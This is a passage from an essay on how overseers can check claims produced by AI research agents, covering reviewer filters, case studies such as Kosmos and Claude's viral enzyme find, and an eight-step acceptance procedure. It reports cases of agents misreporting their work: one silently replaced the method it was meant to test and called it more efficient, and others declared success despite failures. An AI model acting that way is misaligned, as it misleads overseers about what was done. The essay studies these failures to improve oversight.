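Here p is the share of claims that are valid. The hospital's screening produced 80 real findings and about 1,000 false ones, so an expert with no filter would read 13.5 claims for each real one. At the rates for research mathematics, voting would reduce this to 9.4 and OSVERIFY to 6.5. Each filter would discard 4 of the 80 real findings, and OSVERIFY would still leave about 420 false ones. The reduction in reading could be much smaller for medical claims, because a mistake in a proof appears in the text, but diabetes may not appear in the hospital's write-up.

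The 46% figure also depends on rejection thresholds that the researchers chose using the same solutions on which they measured performance. The research set had only 35 valid solutions, so a 5% limit allowed the filter to reject just one of them. OSVERIFY's performance on the Putnam problems held up when the researchers set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions. It rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones. But the valid Putnam solutions were official answers and the invalid ones came from language models, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

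To set the threshold for such a filter, overseers need enough claims of the same kind that are known to be valid. Mathematicians have plenty of correct proofs, but a field in which agents are producing a new kind of claim may not have enough valid examples.

Nie and colleagues also used OSVERIFY with more advanced models to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. OSVERIFY found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after corrections. A filter that rejected every paper with a confirmed mistake would have discarded all 11. The validator therefore needs to distinguish mistakes that authors can repair from those that invalidate the result.

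### People, AI and both together

People who use AI don't necessarily catch more errors than people who don't. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, look for errors in its code or data, and propose two robustness checks (further analyses to test whether the conclusion held up). Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead.

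| | People only | People with ChatGPT | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced the results about as often as teams without it but found fewer than half as many major errors. To reproduce a result, a team only had to get the published numbers from the original code, which it could do without noticing that the code defined a variable wrongly.

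The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so its figures for ChatGPT are out of date. The ChatGPT-led teams also faced an artificial ban on reading the paper, code or data themselves, and had to pass everything through the chatbot. The researchers call the 37% reproduction rate a lower bound on what AI can do. The comparison between the other two groups is still a useful warning, though it needs repeating with current models.

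King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers of 119 medical articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

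A good review can still miss a fatal flaw, and ratings of reviews can't show how often that happens unless someone knows which flaws the papers contain. Ratings are more useful for judging whether a review's criticisms are important. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating the correctness, significance and supporting evidence of 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. AI reviewers tended to exaggerate minor problems, lose track of material in long papers and misunderstand the methods customary in a subfield, which human reviewers rarely did.

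This suggests that AI reviewers should search widely for possible problems and specialists should decide which ones matter. Specialists can also disagree, as the reviewers with PhD-level training did in Miao and colleagues' experiment, so an overseer should ask more than one specialist about important claims.

### Shared blind spots

A second AI reviewer is useful only if it catches some of what the first one misses. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in 15 astrophysics papers and compared which errors six reviewing systems found. The correlation between any two systems' detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they caught exactly the same errors.

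Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of errors, and their detections have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, and their misses are independent, both would miss 16% of errors. With the correlations measured in astrophysics, both would miss between 21% and 29%. A second system is therefore well worth having, but an overseer who assumed the two were independent would underestimate how many errors both miss.

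*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped far more than human reviewers' did, so an all-AI panel would offer a narrower range of views. Good reviewers should agree about obvious flaws, so overlap isn't always a bad sign. To find shared blind spots, overseers have to plant flaws and count those that every reviewer misses.

Asking the same model again helps less than its single-attempt success rate suggests. In Son and colleagues' experiment, o3 found an average of 18.4% of the errors in one attempt. If every error had the same chance of detection on each attempt, four attempts would have found about 56%, but they found only 37.8%. Some errors were evidently much harder for the model to detect, and it kept missing them. Nie and colleagues saw a similar limit with voting on the Putnam problems. Increasing the number of judgments from 16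 to 64 didn't increase the share of invalid solutions rejected.

Changing how a reviewer searches may catch more errors than repeating the same review. OSVERIFY found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it. This is a single case, reported by the method's developers, but it shows that an overseer can conclude little from the number of reviews a claim has passed.

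## AI-generated findings tested after they were announced

Studies that plant flaws measure how reviewers handle deliberate errors. AI systems may make different mistakes in real research, and one way to find them is to look at what happened when other people tested a few announced findings.

### Kosmos and the random genes

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours, alternating between analysing the data and reading papers. In a typical run it reads about 1,500 papers and runs about 42,000 lines of code, which no reviewer is likely to retrace.

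In November 2025, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They rebuilt each analysis in a simple form, then repeated it thousands of times with randomly chosen genes in place of the ones Kosmos had named. If random genes predict the outcome equally well, there is nothing special about Kosmos's choice. One hypothesis named two genes, so there were four claims to test:

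| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-damage genes predict the response of p53, a protein that reacts to damaged DNA | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 76% | False |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34% | Not supported |
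| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | The same 16 | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
| Twelve genes predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613 | 1.7% | Uncertain |

Calling the first claim false is too strong, because four cell lines were too few to establish or refute it. For the same reason, Kosmos should not have presented it as a finding. The test compared rankings, and four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways. Of these, 18 (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40, positive or negative, which is almost exactly the proportion found among the random genes. Even a perfect correlation would have had a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.08.

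The CDO1 result is less secure than it looks, because its strength depends on how Kosmos found the gene. If Kosmos picked CDO1 from the literature before looking at the data, a result that only 1 in 256 random genes can match is good evidence. But if it scanned 200 genes and reported the best, it had about a 54% chance of finding one that good by luck, treating the genes as independent. At that rate, about 80 of the roughly 20,000 human genes should do as well as CDO1. Random genes, like any null data, correct for such a search only if the same search is run on them.

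The prostate cancer signature did better than most random gene sets on concordance, the share of patient pairs that the score puts in the right order (guessing gives 0.5). Its hazard ratio, which describes how quickly risk rises with the score, was 2.46, but 37% of the random sets had a hazard ratio at least as extreme. The two measures can disagree because a hazard ratio depends on the units of the score, so a score that hardly varies between patients can have a large hazard ratio without separating them well. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the signature largely measures how fast the cancer cells are dividing, which many random gene sets also measure.

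They acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos. Their test could expose a weak claim, but confirming the CDO1 finding would require new cell lines. They also note that genes in the same pathway are not independent, so a random set is an imperfect substitute for a real one.

Even so, the method takes little work and doesn't require a trace log. To test the hospital's claim, the overseer could count how many other drugs seem to protect against the eye disease as strongly as the blood-pressure drug does.

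### What the developers' audit measured

Kosmos's developers had reported much higher accuracy. In *Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery*, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) describe how outside scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations combining the two | 57.9% |
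| All statements | 79.4% |

The overall figure is high because most statements were about data or literature. A discovery usually depends on interpretations, which were right little more than half the time. Only about 19 of the statements were interpretations, so their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from a third to four fifths.

A discovery also depends on several statements all being right. If it depends on five results from data analysis and one interpretation, and errors are independent, all six are right about 26% of the time (0.855⁵ × 0.579). The results of the audit and the outside test are therefore compatible. An auditor who checks statements one at a time could mark a correlation from four cell lines as accurate because it was calculated correctly, even though it provides almost no evidence.

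### A repeating pattern in viruses

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The agents searched 1.9 billion clusters of proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the search in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

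*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that ran for 21.5 hours without human input. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to review. The announced finding came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern. The agent then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

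The team named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of repeating units, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

Anyone with the DNA sequences can check the announcement's claim that the repeats exist. It is harder to establish whether the repeats have anything to do with the enzyme, because among 200,000 clusters, some enzymes will have unusual neighbours by chance. Yoon and colleagues found the array beside a whole family of the enzymes, which makes coincidence less likely, but related viruses may have inherited the arrangement from a common ancestor.

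There is also evidence that the repeats do something. Human scientists in Anthropic's laboratory found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin reports that in published data on a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs, and nobody had shown that the system edits genes.

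In the first weeks, outside confirmation was mostly expert opinion. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang, who read the preprint, called the work "genuinely intriguing", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Another biochemist, Aaron Engelhart, said the results were preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing.

The strongest outside support for the repeats came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen, a biologist who disputed the discovery. He said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had shared unpublished work with Claude, and that Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained on it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts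 and knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

If Mestre is right about what his team saw, two groups noticed the same pattern, which is further evidence that it is real. Whether training helped Claude notice the pattern hardly affects that claim, because anyone can read the DNA. It matters much more to an overseer who wants to use ART as evidence of how good the agents are at making discoveries. Yoon and colleagues say that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly from the DNA. Transcripts can show what an agent looked at, but they can't rule out that its training made it more likely to notice the repeats.

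Critics also disputed whether to call this an AI discovery. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said Claude had found the system "autonomously", with only high-level direction. Bot Mutiny points out that the technical report describes a second phase in which the human authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, quotes the view that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

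An overseer can leave the argument about credit unsettled. It is enough to accept the repeats, treat their role during infection as promising, and wait for evidence about what the system does.

### New materials that were already known

An earlier case shows that a lab can make a material but misidentify it. In 2023, a team led by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that in 17 days its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Calculations had predicted that these compounds would be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, the peaks that appear when X-rays scatter off a crystal.

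Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the A-Lab team's diffraction results and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Some of the software's fits were too poor to identify a material. In other cases, the software had overlooked disorder. For example, the calculations might predict a crystal in which two metals alternate in a regular pattern, while the metals in the real powder are scattered at random over the same positions. The powder is then a different material, and often one that chemists already know. The diffraction pattern of the regular version may differ only by a few weak extra peaks, so an automatic fit can easily confuse the two.

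The number of claimed successes did little to guard against error, because the same software had judged them all. Under Kamitani and Shirakawa's formula for correlated examples, 41 successes with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the team had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. A similar problem arose in 2025, when Microsoft researchers presented a tantalum–chromium oxide that their MatterGen model had proposed and a laboratory had made. They noted that the two metals were disordered in the real sample. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, argued that this disorder made it a compound that chemists had described in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training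 data. A search for the predicted structure might not have revealed this, so the overseer has to compare the material the laboratory actually made with known ones.

### Protein designs that worked

Some AI-generated claims have done well in tests by outside laboratories. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that two of its models had designed minibinders, small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target protein. Two external laboratories tested them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that 14 of 15 targets had at least one working design. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports 354 confirmed binders from 1,320 designs, or 27%.

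The total of 354 apparent binders is better evidence than the apparent successes on 14 targets. If none of the designs worked but the laboratory test wrongly reported binding 1% of the time, a target with 88 designs, the average number, would still have a 59% chance of at least one apparent success. But the whole campaign would produce only about 13 apparent binders.

Enterprise DNA compares the success rate with 10–15% for typical current work. The two rates may not be comparable, because some targets are easier than others and laboratories can set different standards for what counts as binding. The tests don't show that any of the proteins would work as a drug.

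Still, a laboratory can check this kind of claim directly by making the protein and measuring whether it binds, whereas testing the hospital's claim would require a clinical trial.

### The candidates nobody announces

The AI-generated claims in these cases usually failed at interpretation, when software or people decided what a powder was or what a pattern meant. A-Lab's robots did make powders, and the viral DNA does contain repeats. An overseer with limited time should probably check the interpretation first.

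These cases are a poor guide to how often such claims fail. Developers announce their best results, and critics tend to examine claims that are prominent or look suspicious. The samples are also tiny. Nusrat and Nusrat judged one of three hypotheses well supported, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, even if the three were a random sample. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a review, notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI scientists, but describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

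The number of discarded candidates would help, but developers often don't publish it. For ART, the public knows that the agents filed 19 reports. An overseer would need a verdict on each report to estimate how often the agents are right. Based on the announcement of ART alone, the rate could be anywhere from 1 in 19, if ART is the only real finding, to 100%, if all the reports hold up.

The same problem affects laboratory confirmation. Even an accurate laboratory will confirm some worthless candidates if a company sends it enough of them, so independent confirmation is much weaker evidence if the company doesn't disclose how many it sent. The binder campaign is more convincing than most because the number of designs is public.

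In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used a chain of AI agents to attempt four machine-learning papers, with ideas narrowed down from a collection of more than 135 published papers. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that passed three AI reviewers, a human reviewer and a code check, and a conference for AI-written research accepted it. Trehan and Chopra also reported the failures, so readers can see that the accepted paper was the only success in four attempts.

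The failed attempts also revealed errors that the accepted paper could not. In one attempt, the agent ran into computing limits after completing 1% of the planned training. It rewrote the program with a simpler method, abandoning the idea it was supposed to test, and described the replacement as more efficient. Trehan and Chopra also found that agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. People stopped most of the failed experiments, so the success rate of one in four reflects the work of both the agents and their human supervisors.

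## A standard for accepting claims that reviewers cannot reproduce

No rule required Trehan and Chopra to report their three failed attempts. Five proposals from 2026 would set rules for claims from large or automated searches, though each covers a different part of the problem.

| Proposal | Who must act | What they must do | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules for searches | Physicists who claim a discovery | State everything they searched, report a global p-value and confirm leads on fresh data | Parts are routine, but the thresholds are new |
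| Falsification-first review | Authors, reviewers and publishers | Try to break each claim and publish the attempts with it | Only in related software, such as POPPER |
| Central register of hypotheses | Operators of AI research systems | File every hypothesis before testing it | No |
| Study contracts | Researchers, and the person who approves the study | Fix the study and the largest claim it could support before the agent starts | A prototype and a very small test |
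| Comprehension audits | Frontier AI companies and outside auditors | Have the responsible staff explain the work without AI help | No |

### What the proposals would catch

The physicists' rules, which Grosso and colleagues offer as starting points for discussion, are the closest to existing practice. ATLAS's evidence for the Higgs boson would have met their global 5σ threshold, but CMS would have needed about 5.5σ locally. Physicists would also publish leads that pass screening, labelled as such, so that others could follow them up. The rules leave open whether to require stronger evidence for results that depend mainly on systematic uncertainties. This is a large gap for an overseer, since OPERA and BICEP2 would both have met a 5σ threshold.

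*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* proposes a more direct way to deal with artefacts. An author's agent would list other explanations for a result, such as a difference between the patient groups, and run checks that the claim should fail if one of them were responsible. Publishers would require a runnable analysis, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute it. Without an experiment, the claim would count only as a hypothesis.

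The paper shows why this is needed with two agents that analyzed the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and it did (p = 0.0006). The other was told to find no link, and it did too (p = 0.855). But these results conflict less than they seem to. The first agent estimated that each extra unit of vitamin D lowers a depression score by 0.0045 points. The second agent's 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.0050 to a rise of 0.0060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was mainly less precise. A reviewer's agent could "break" a true claim in the same way, so it should have to show that its check would have detected the effect.

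Agents may also fail to recognise a refutation when they find one. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases. Using several models may not add much variety. In Bisht and colleagues' own experiment on materials science papers, ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to about 3.6 distinct ideas, compared with 2.9 for ten from a single model. The experiment tested new hypotheses, not criticisms, but AI critics could easily have the same problem.

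Bisht and colleagues want AI research systems to file every hypothesis in a central, machine-readable register before running any simulation or automated laboratory test. Software could file them automatically, so that skipping this step would take a deliberate decision. For the hospital's agent, the register would hold a million entries, giving the overseer the count needed for a Bonferroni correction. The filing dates would be less useful, because the hospital's records already exist and the agent could look at them before filing. A date is much better evidence that a hypothesis came before the results when nobody has yet collected the data. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on a single register, and compliance with it, would be hard to get.

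Waks and Glocker (2026) argue in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* that reviewers can't detect some faults from the finished work alone. Suppose a report contains no test at a second hospital. The study is incomplete if the approved plan required one, but may be fine otherwise, and a reviewer who sees only the report can't tell which. Under a study contract, a person approves the hypothesis, question, data, comparisons, decision rules and expected runs in advance. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the report must account for the other four. The agent can still adapt within the contract's limits. Outside them, it needs a new approval or must label the work exploratory.

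Waks and Glocker wrote eight study packages and planted one fault in each. A program that could see the approved study caught all eight. Eighteen AI judges saw only the finished packages. They flagged the six faults that left a contradiction in 101 of 108 judgments, but flagged the two faults in which something was missing in only 3 of 36. Waks and Glocker say the comparison is unfair because the program had more information and a rule written for each fault. The results do support their narrower point that a reviewer needs to know what the package should have contained.

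Comprehension audits test people instead of studies. Under Bodkin and colleagues' plan, an outside auditor would choose a piece of work at an AI company and spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. After repeated failures, a whole unit could lose its permission to release anything.

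A team could pass the audit and still be wrong, since the auditors would not count an error of scientific judgment as a failure of understanding. But in the hospital's case, an audit could show that somebody knows which patients the agent left out, and why. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits. If a tenth of the company's work would fail, the pilot would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The pilot would take the auditors about 1,000 hours, or 45 hours per audit.

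### An ordered procedure

None of the five proposals deals fully with both chance and artefacts. The procedure below combines the proposals with methods that physicists and statisticians already use. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | What happens | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare the search | The operators state the data, the range of hypotheses and the rule for reporting a result, and set some data aside | Someone redraws the boundaries of the search around the result |
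| 2. Keep the log | The system that runs the agent's code records every run, including failures | The agent tries many analyses and reports one |
| 3. Run the pipeline on null data | The whole search, including the choice of what to report, runs where there is nothing to find | Chance produces an impressive result |
| 4. Plant signals | The overseer adds known effects in secret | The search misses real effects, or reviewers reject everything |
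| 5. Freeze the method | Nobody changes the code, model or prompts any further | Someone adjusts the analysis until it gives the desired answer |
| 6. Confirm on withheld data | The frozen method runs once on the data set aside in step 1 | The result fits accidents of the first dataset |
| 7. Test independently | Another team uses an instrument or method that should not share the same faults | A systematic artefact produces the result |
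| 8. State the claim at the level earned | The report says what the evidence supports and names the stronger claim that it does not | Readers take an association for a cause, or a lead for a discovery |

The operators have to set data aside at the start, because an agent's exposure to data can't be undone. Tests with null data and planted signals come before the freeze so that there is still time to repair any faults they expose. An error rate applies only to the version that produced it, so the overseer should measure both error rates again after any repair. It also helps to decide before the search which artefacts must be ruled out for each candidate, as Breakthrough Listen now does with its BLC1 framework.

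For step 2, *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) offers a six-level scale of how well researchers have documented and checked an AI agent's part in a result. At level 1, the code and data are consistent and pass their tests on the researcher's own computer. Level 2 adds publication of the data and a statement of how the researcher used AI. Level 3 adds instructions for reproducing the result, ideally to the last byte, and level 4 adds the full history, with every prompt. At level 5, the researcher uses a different AI agent to build a new analysis from the published description, and its results must fall within ranges stated in advance. At level 6, independent researchers publicly confirm that they have done the same.

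Barnes stresses that even level 6 doesn't show that a result is true. If the hospital never recorded who had diabetes, every rebuilt analysis would show the same spurious protection. Rebuilding an analysis is a good way to catch programming errors, though, and a second agent makes it easy. Barnes's software can so far take a project only to level 3.

For step 8, Li's *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) matches the wording of a claim to its evidence on a ladder from L0 to L6. At L0, an AI system has only proposed something. At L3, independent data support it, at L4 it holds up under intervention, and at L6 there is evidence that a drug or material is safe and effective in use. Li would let the A-Lab team claim that it has an automated way to make target compounds, but not yet that it has discovered new materials.

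After a successful test at a second hospital, the eye-disease claim might read: "Patients on this drug developed the disease less often at both hospitals. This does not show that the drug prevents the disease." The ladder is only a rough guide, because evidence doesn't always arrive in that order. A randomised trial at one hospital could show that the drug works there before anyone has replicated the original association.

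### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much steps 6 and 7 contribute. Suppose again that 100 of the agent's million hypotheses are true. The agent now screens at p < 0.0001, ten times stricter than before, and uses about a third more patients so that it still detects 80% of the real effects. It flags 80 true hypotheses and about 100 false ones.

A second hospital then tests all of these on fresh data at p < 0.001, again detecting 80% of real effects. That leaves about 64 true findings and an average of 0.1 false ones, so a chance finding would pass this test in about one search in ten. Fewer than 0.2% of all confirmed findings would be false.

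Now add ten false hypotheses that look true because of systematic artefacts, such as doctors' habit of not giving the drug to diabetics. Doctors at the second hospital have the same habits, so all ten pass both tests. Finally, suppose an independent test, such as a randomised trial, passes 90% of the true findings but only one of these ten false ones.

| Stage | True | False by chance | Artefacts | Share that is false |
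|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by screening | 80 | 100 | 10 | 58% |
| Confirmed on fresh data | 64 | 0.1 | 10 | 14% |
| Passed the independent test | 58 | Almost none | 1 | 2% |

Testing on fresh data removes nearly all the chance findings but none of the artefacts. A stricter threshold at the second hospital would remove some true findings and leave the artefacts, so the share of findings that are false would rise above 14%.

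The value of an independent test depends on how many artefacts it stops, and *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) points out that independence is a matter of degree. If the test stopped only five of the ten artefacts, about 8% of the accepted findings would be false. Testing at a third hospital with the same prescribing habits would stop none of them.

The number of artefacts is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. If there were one artefact instead of ten, about 2% of the findings confirmed on fresh data would be false, and if there were 100, 61% would be. An overseer can't estimate the number from shuffled records, because shuffling hides artefacts. An overseer who can't run independent tests on all 74 findings could test a random sample. If ten of the 74 were artefacts, a sample of 20 would include at least one about 97% of the time. A failed test in the sample would be a good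 reason to hold back the rest of the findings.

### Matching the standard to the decision

A 14% chance of error is fine for deciding what to study next but not for deciding what millions of people should take. The simplest way to set a threshold is to compare what a mistake would cost with what a correct decision would gain. Acting on a claim is worthwhile if:

probability that the claim is true > loss / (loss + gain)

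Here "loss" is the harm from acting on a false claim, and "gain" is the benefit from acting on a true one. The ratios in this table are again invented:

| Decision | Loss compared with gain | Probability needed | Where the example reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow up a lead | 1 to 20 | 5% | After screening (42%) |
| Publish it as a finding | 4 to 1 | 80% | After fresh data (86%) |
| Act irreversibly | 50 to 1 | 98% | After the independent test (just over 98%) |

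The lowest threshold is low enough that even the agent's original positive result, with its 7% chance of being true, would be worth following up. The independent test only just meets the highest threshold. A weaker test that stopped half the artefacts would leave the probability at 92%, falling short.

Choosing the ratios is partly a question of values. Patients who have no other treatment may weigh a missed discovery more heavily than a regulator does. Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm. If an epidemic is spreading and the proposed drug is already known to be safe, accepting a false claim would do little harm, so a much lower probability would be enough.

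*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* would divide human attention similarly. Automated checks would cover everything, while people would inspect random samples and flagged items and fully review high-stakes claims. It would also allow lighter oversight of agents that people had verified extensively in the same field, which is reasonable only until the model or prompt changes.

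*Discovery Foundation Models* suggests that an AI system can keep a speculative idea in its memory if it also records how uncertain the idea is. But a claim should pass stronger and more independent tests before it changes laboratory practice or the system's own tools. Otherwise, one false finding could become an assumption in thousands of later runs.

### Cost and lost discoveries

Running all eight steps on every hypothesis would be too expensive, but most hypotheses drop out early. In the worked example, a million go through automated screening, 190 need fresh data and 74 reach the independent test. Automation lowers some of these costs. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that if an agent can produce analyses for almost nothing, it can also try to refute them for almost nothing. That holds for new analyses of old data, but not for clinical trials, which cost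 the same whoever thought of the hypothesis.

Some checks may even become less useful because AI makes analyses so easy to run. Economics papers commonly report around 50 extra analyses to show that a result is robust. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites a calculation that a paper would now need about 7,000 to keep the false discovery rate where it was before AI. A single independent test would probably be a better use of the reviewers' time.

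Strict standards also reject true claims. Two stages of testing lose 36 of the 100 real effects in the example, and the independent test loses another six. In Grosso and colleagues' simulation, the Bonferroni correction missed about a third of even the strongest planted signals.

The overseer can recover some of these lost discoveries by collecting more data at the second stage, where few candidates remain. About 45% more patients at the second hospital would raise its detection rate from 80% to 95% and recover 12 of them. The rest should stay on file as unconfirmed, not false, so that someone can retest them when better data arrive.

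### Confidential data

A hospital can't publish its patients' records, and a company may refuse to publish its model or methods. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a rule for a similar problem, in which AI companies cite private evidence that their models are safe. Under this rule, companies could share restricted evidence in confidence. If they couldn't do that, they could describe the result as context, but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

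The same rule would suit scientific claims. An unseen result may be correct, but the overseer cannot tell it from an incorrect one. Checking it often doesn't require moving the data. The second hospital can run the frozen program on its own records and send back only the totals, or an outside reviewer could check the first hospital's log on the premises. If the hospital allows neither, the claim remains a lead.

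### Rewarding the checklist

Hullman objects to turning good scientific habits into a scoring system. Once journals reward preregistration or replication, researchers will put more effort into those and less into work that is harder to score, such as developing better theories or measuring the right quantity. A high score can also mislead, because a false result caused by leakage may replicate every time. A rule that favours preregistered work also penalises exploration, which is where many discoveries begin.

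Hullman accepts basic integrity checks, such as whether the code reproduces the reported numbers, but objects to treating other signals as general measures of quality. In one example, based on a model of psychology studies, a replication result helped to judge how large an effect was compared with the noise, but did not help to judge whether the effect's direction was right.

This is a good argument against adding up the eight steps to give each paper a mark out of eight. Hullman asks anyone who proposes a signal to say what it is evidence about, which decision it should affect, how it can fail, how reviewers might misread it and how authors might adapt to it. For step 3, the answers would be roughly that a run on null data is evidence about whether chance could have produced the result, and that it should affect whether anyone follows up the lead. It fails if the null data don't resemble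 the real data. A reviewer might wrongly take a good result as evidence against artefacts. An author might choose null data on which false alarms are rare, so the overseer should choose them instead.

Some ways an agent might adapt to the procedure are harder to prevent. Waks and Glocker warn that an agent rewarded for claims that pass could propose narrow, trivial studies that are sure to pass. The procedure can help an overseer decide whether to rely on a claim, but people should judge separately whether the claim was worth investigating.

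### Claims that nobody can test independently

Sometimes step 7 is impossible, for example when only one telescope recorded an exploding star. The overseer can then look for other consequences of the claim, ideally ones that a likely artefact would not produce. If the blood-pressure drug protects patients' eyes, those who take it should not have had healthier eyes before their first dose. If old eye examinations show that they did, the drug can't be the whole explanation. This check uses the same hospital's records, so it is less independent than a trial, but it could expose the diabetes problem.

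If no such test exists either, the claim should stay at the level it has reached. The overseer can accept that the telescope recorded something unusual without accepting an explanation for it, and can say in advance what observation would settle the matter. If someone has to make a decision before then, even a 5% chance of an undiscovered artefact would rule out the irreversible action in the example, which needed a probability of 98%.
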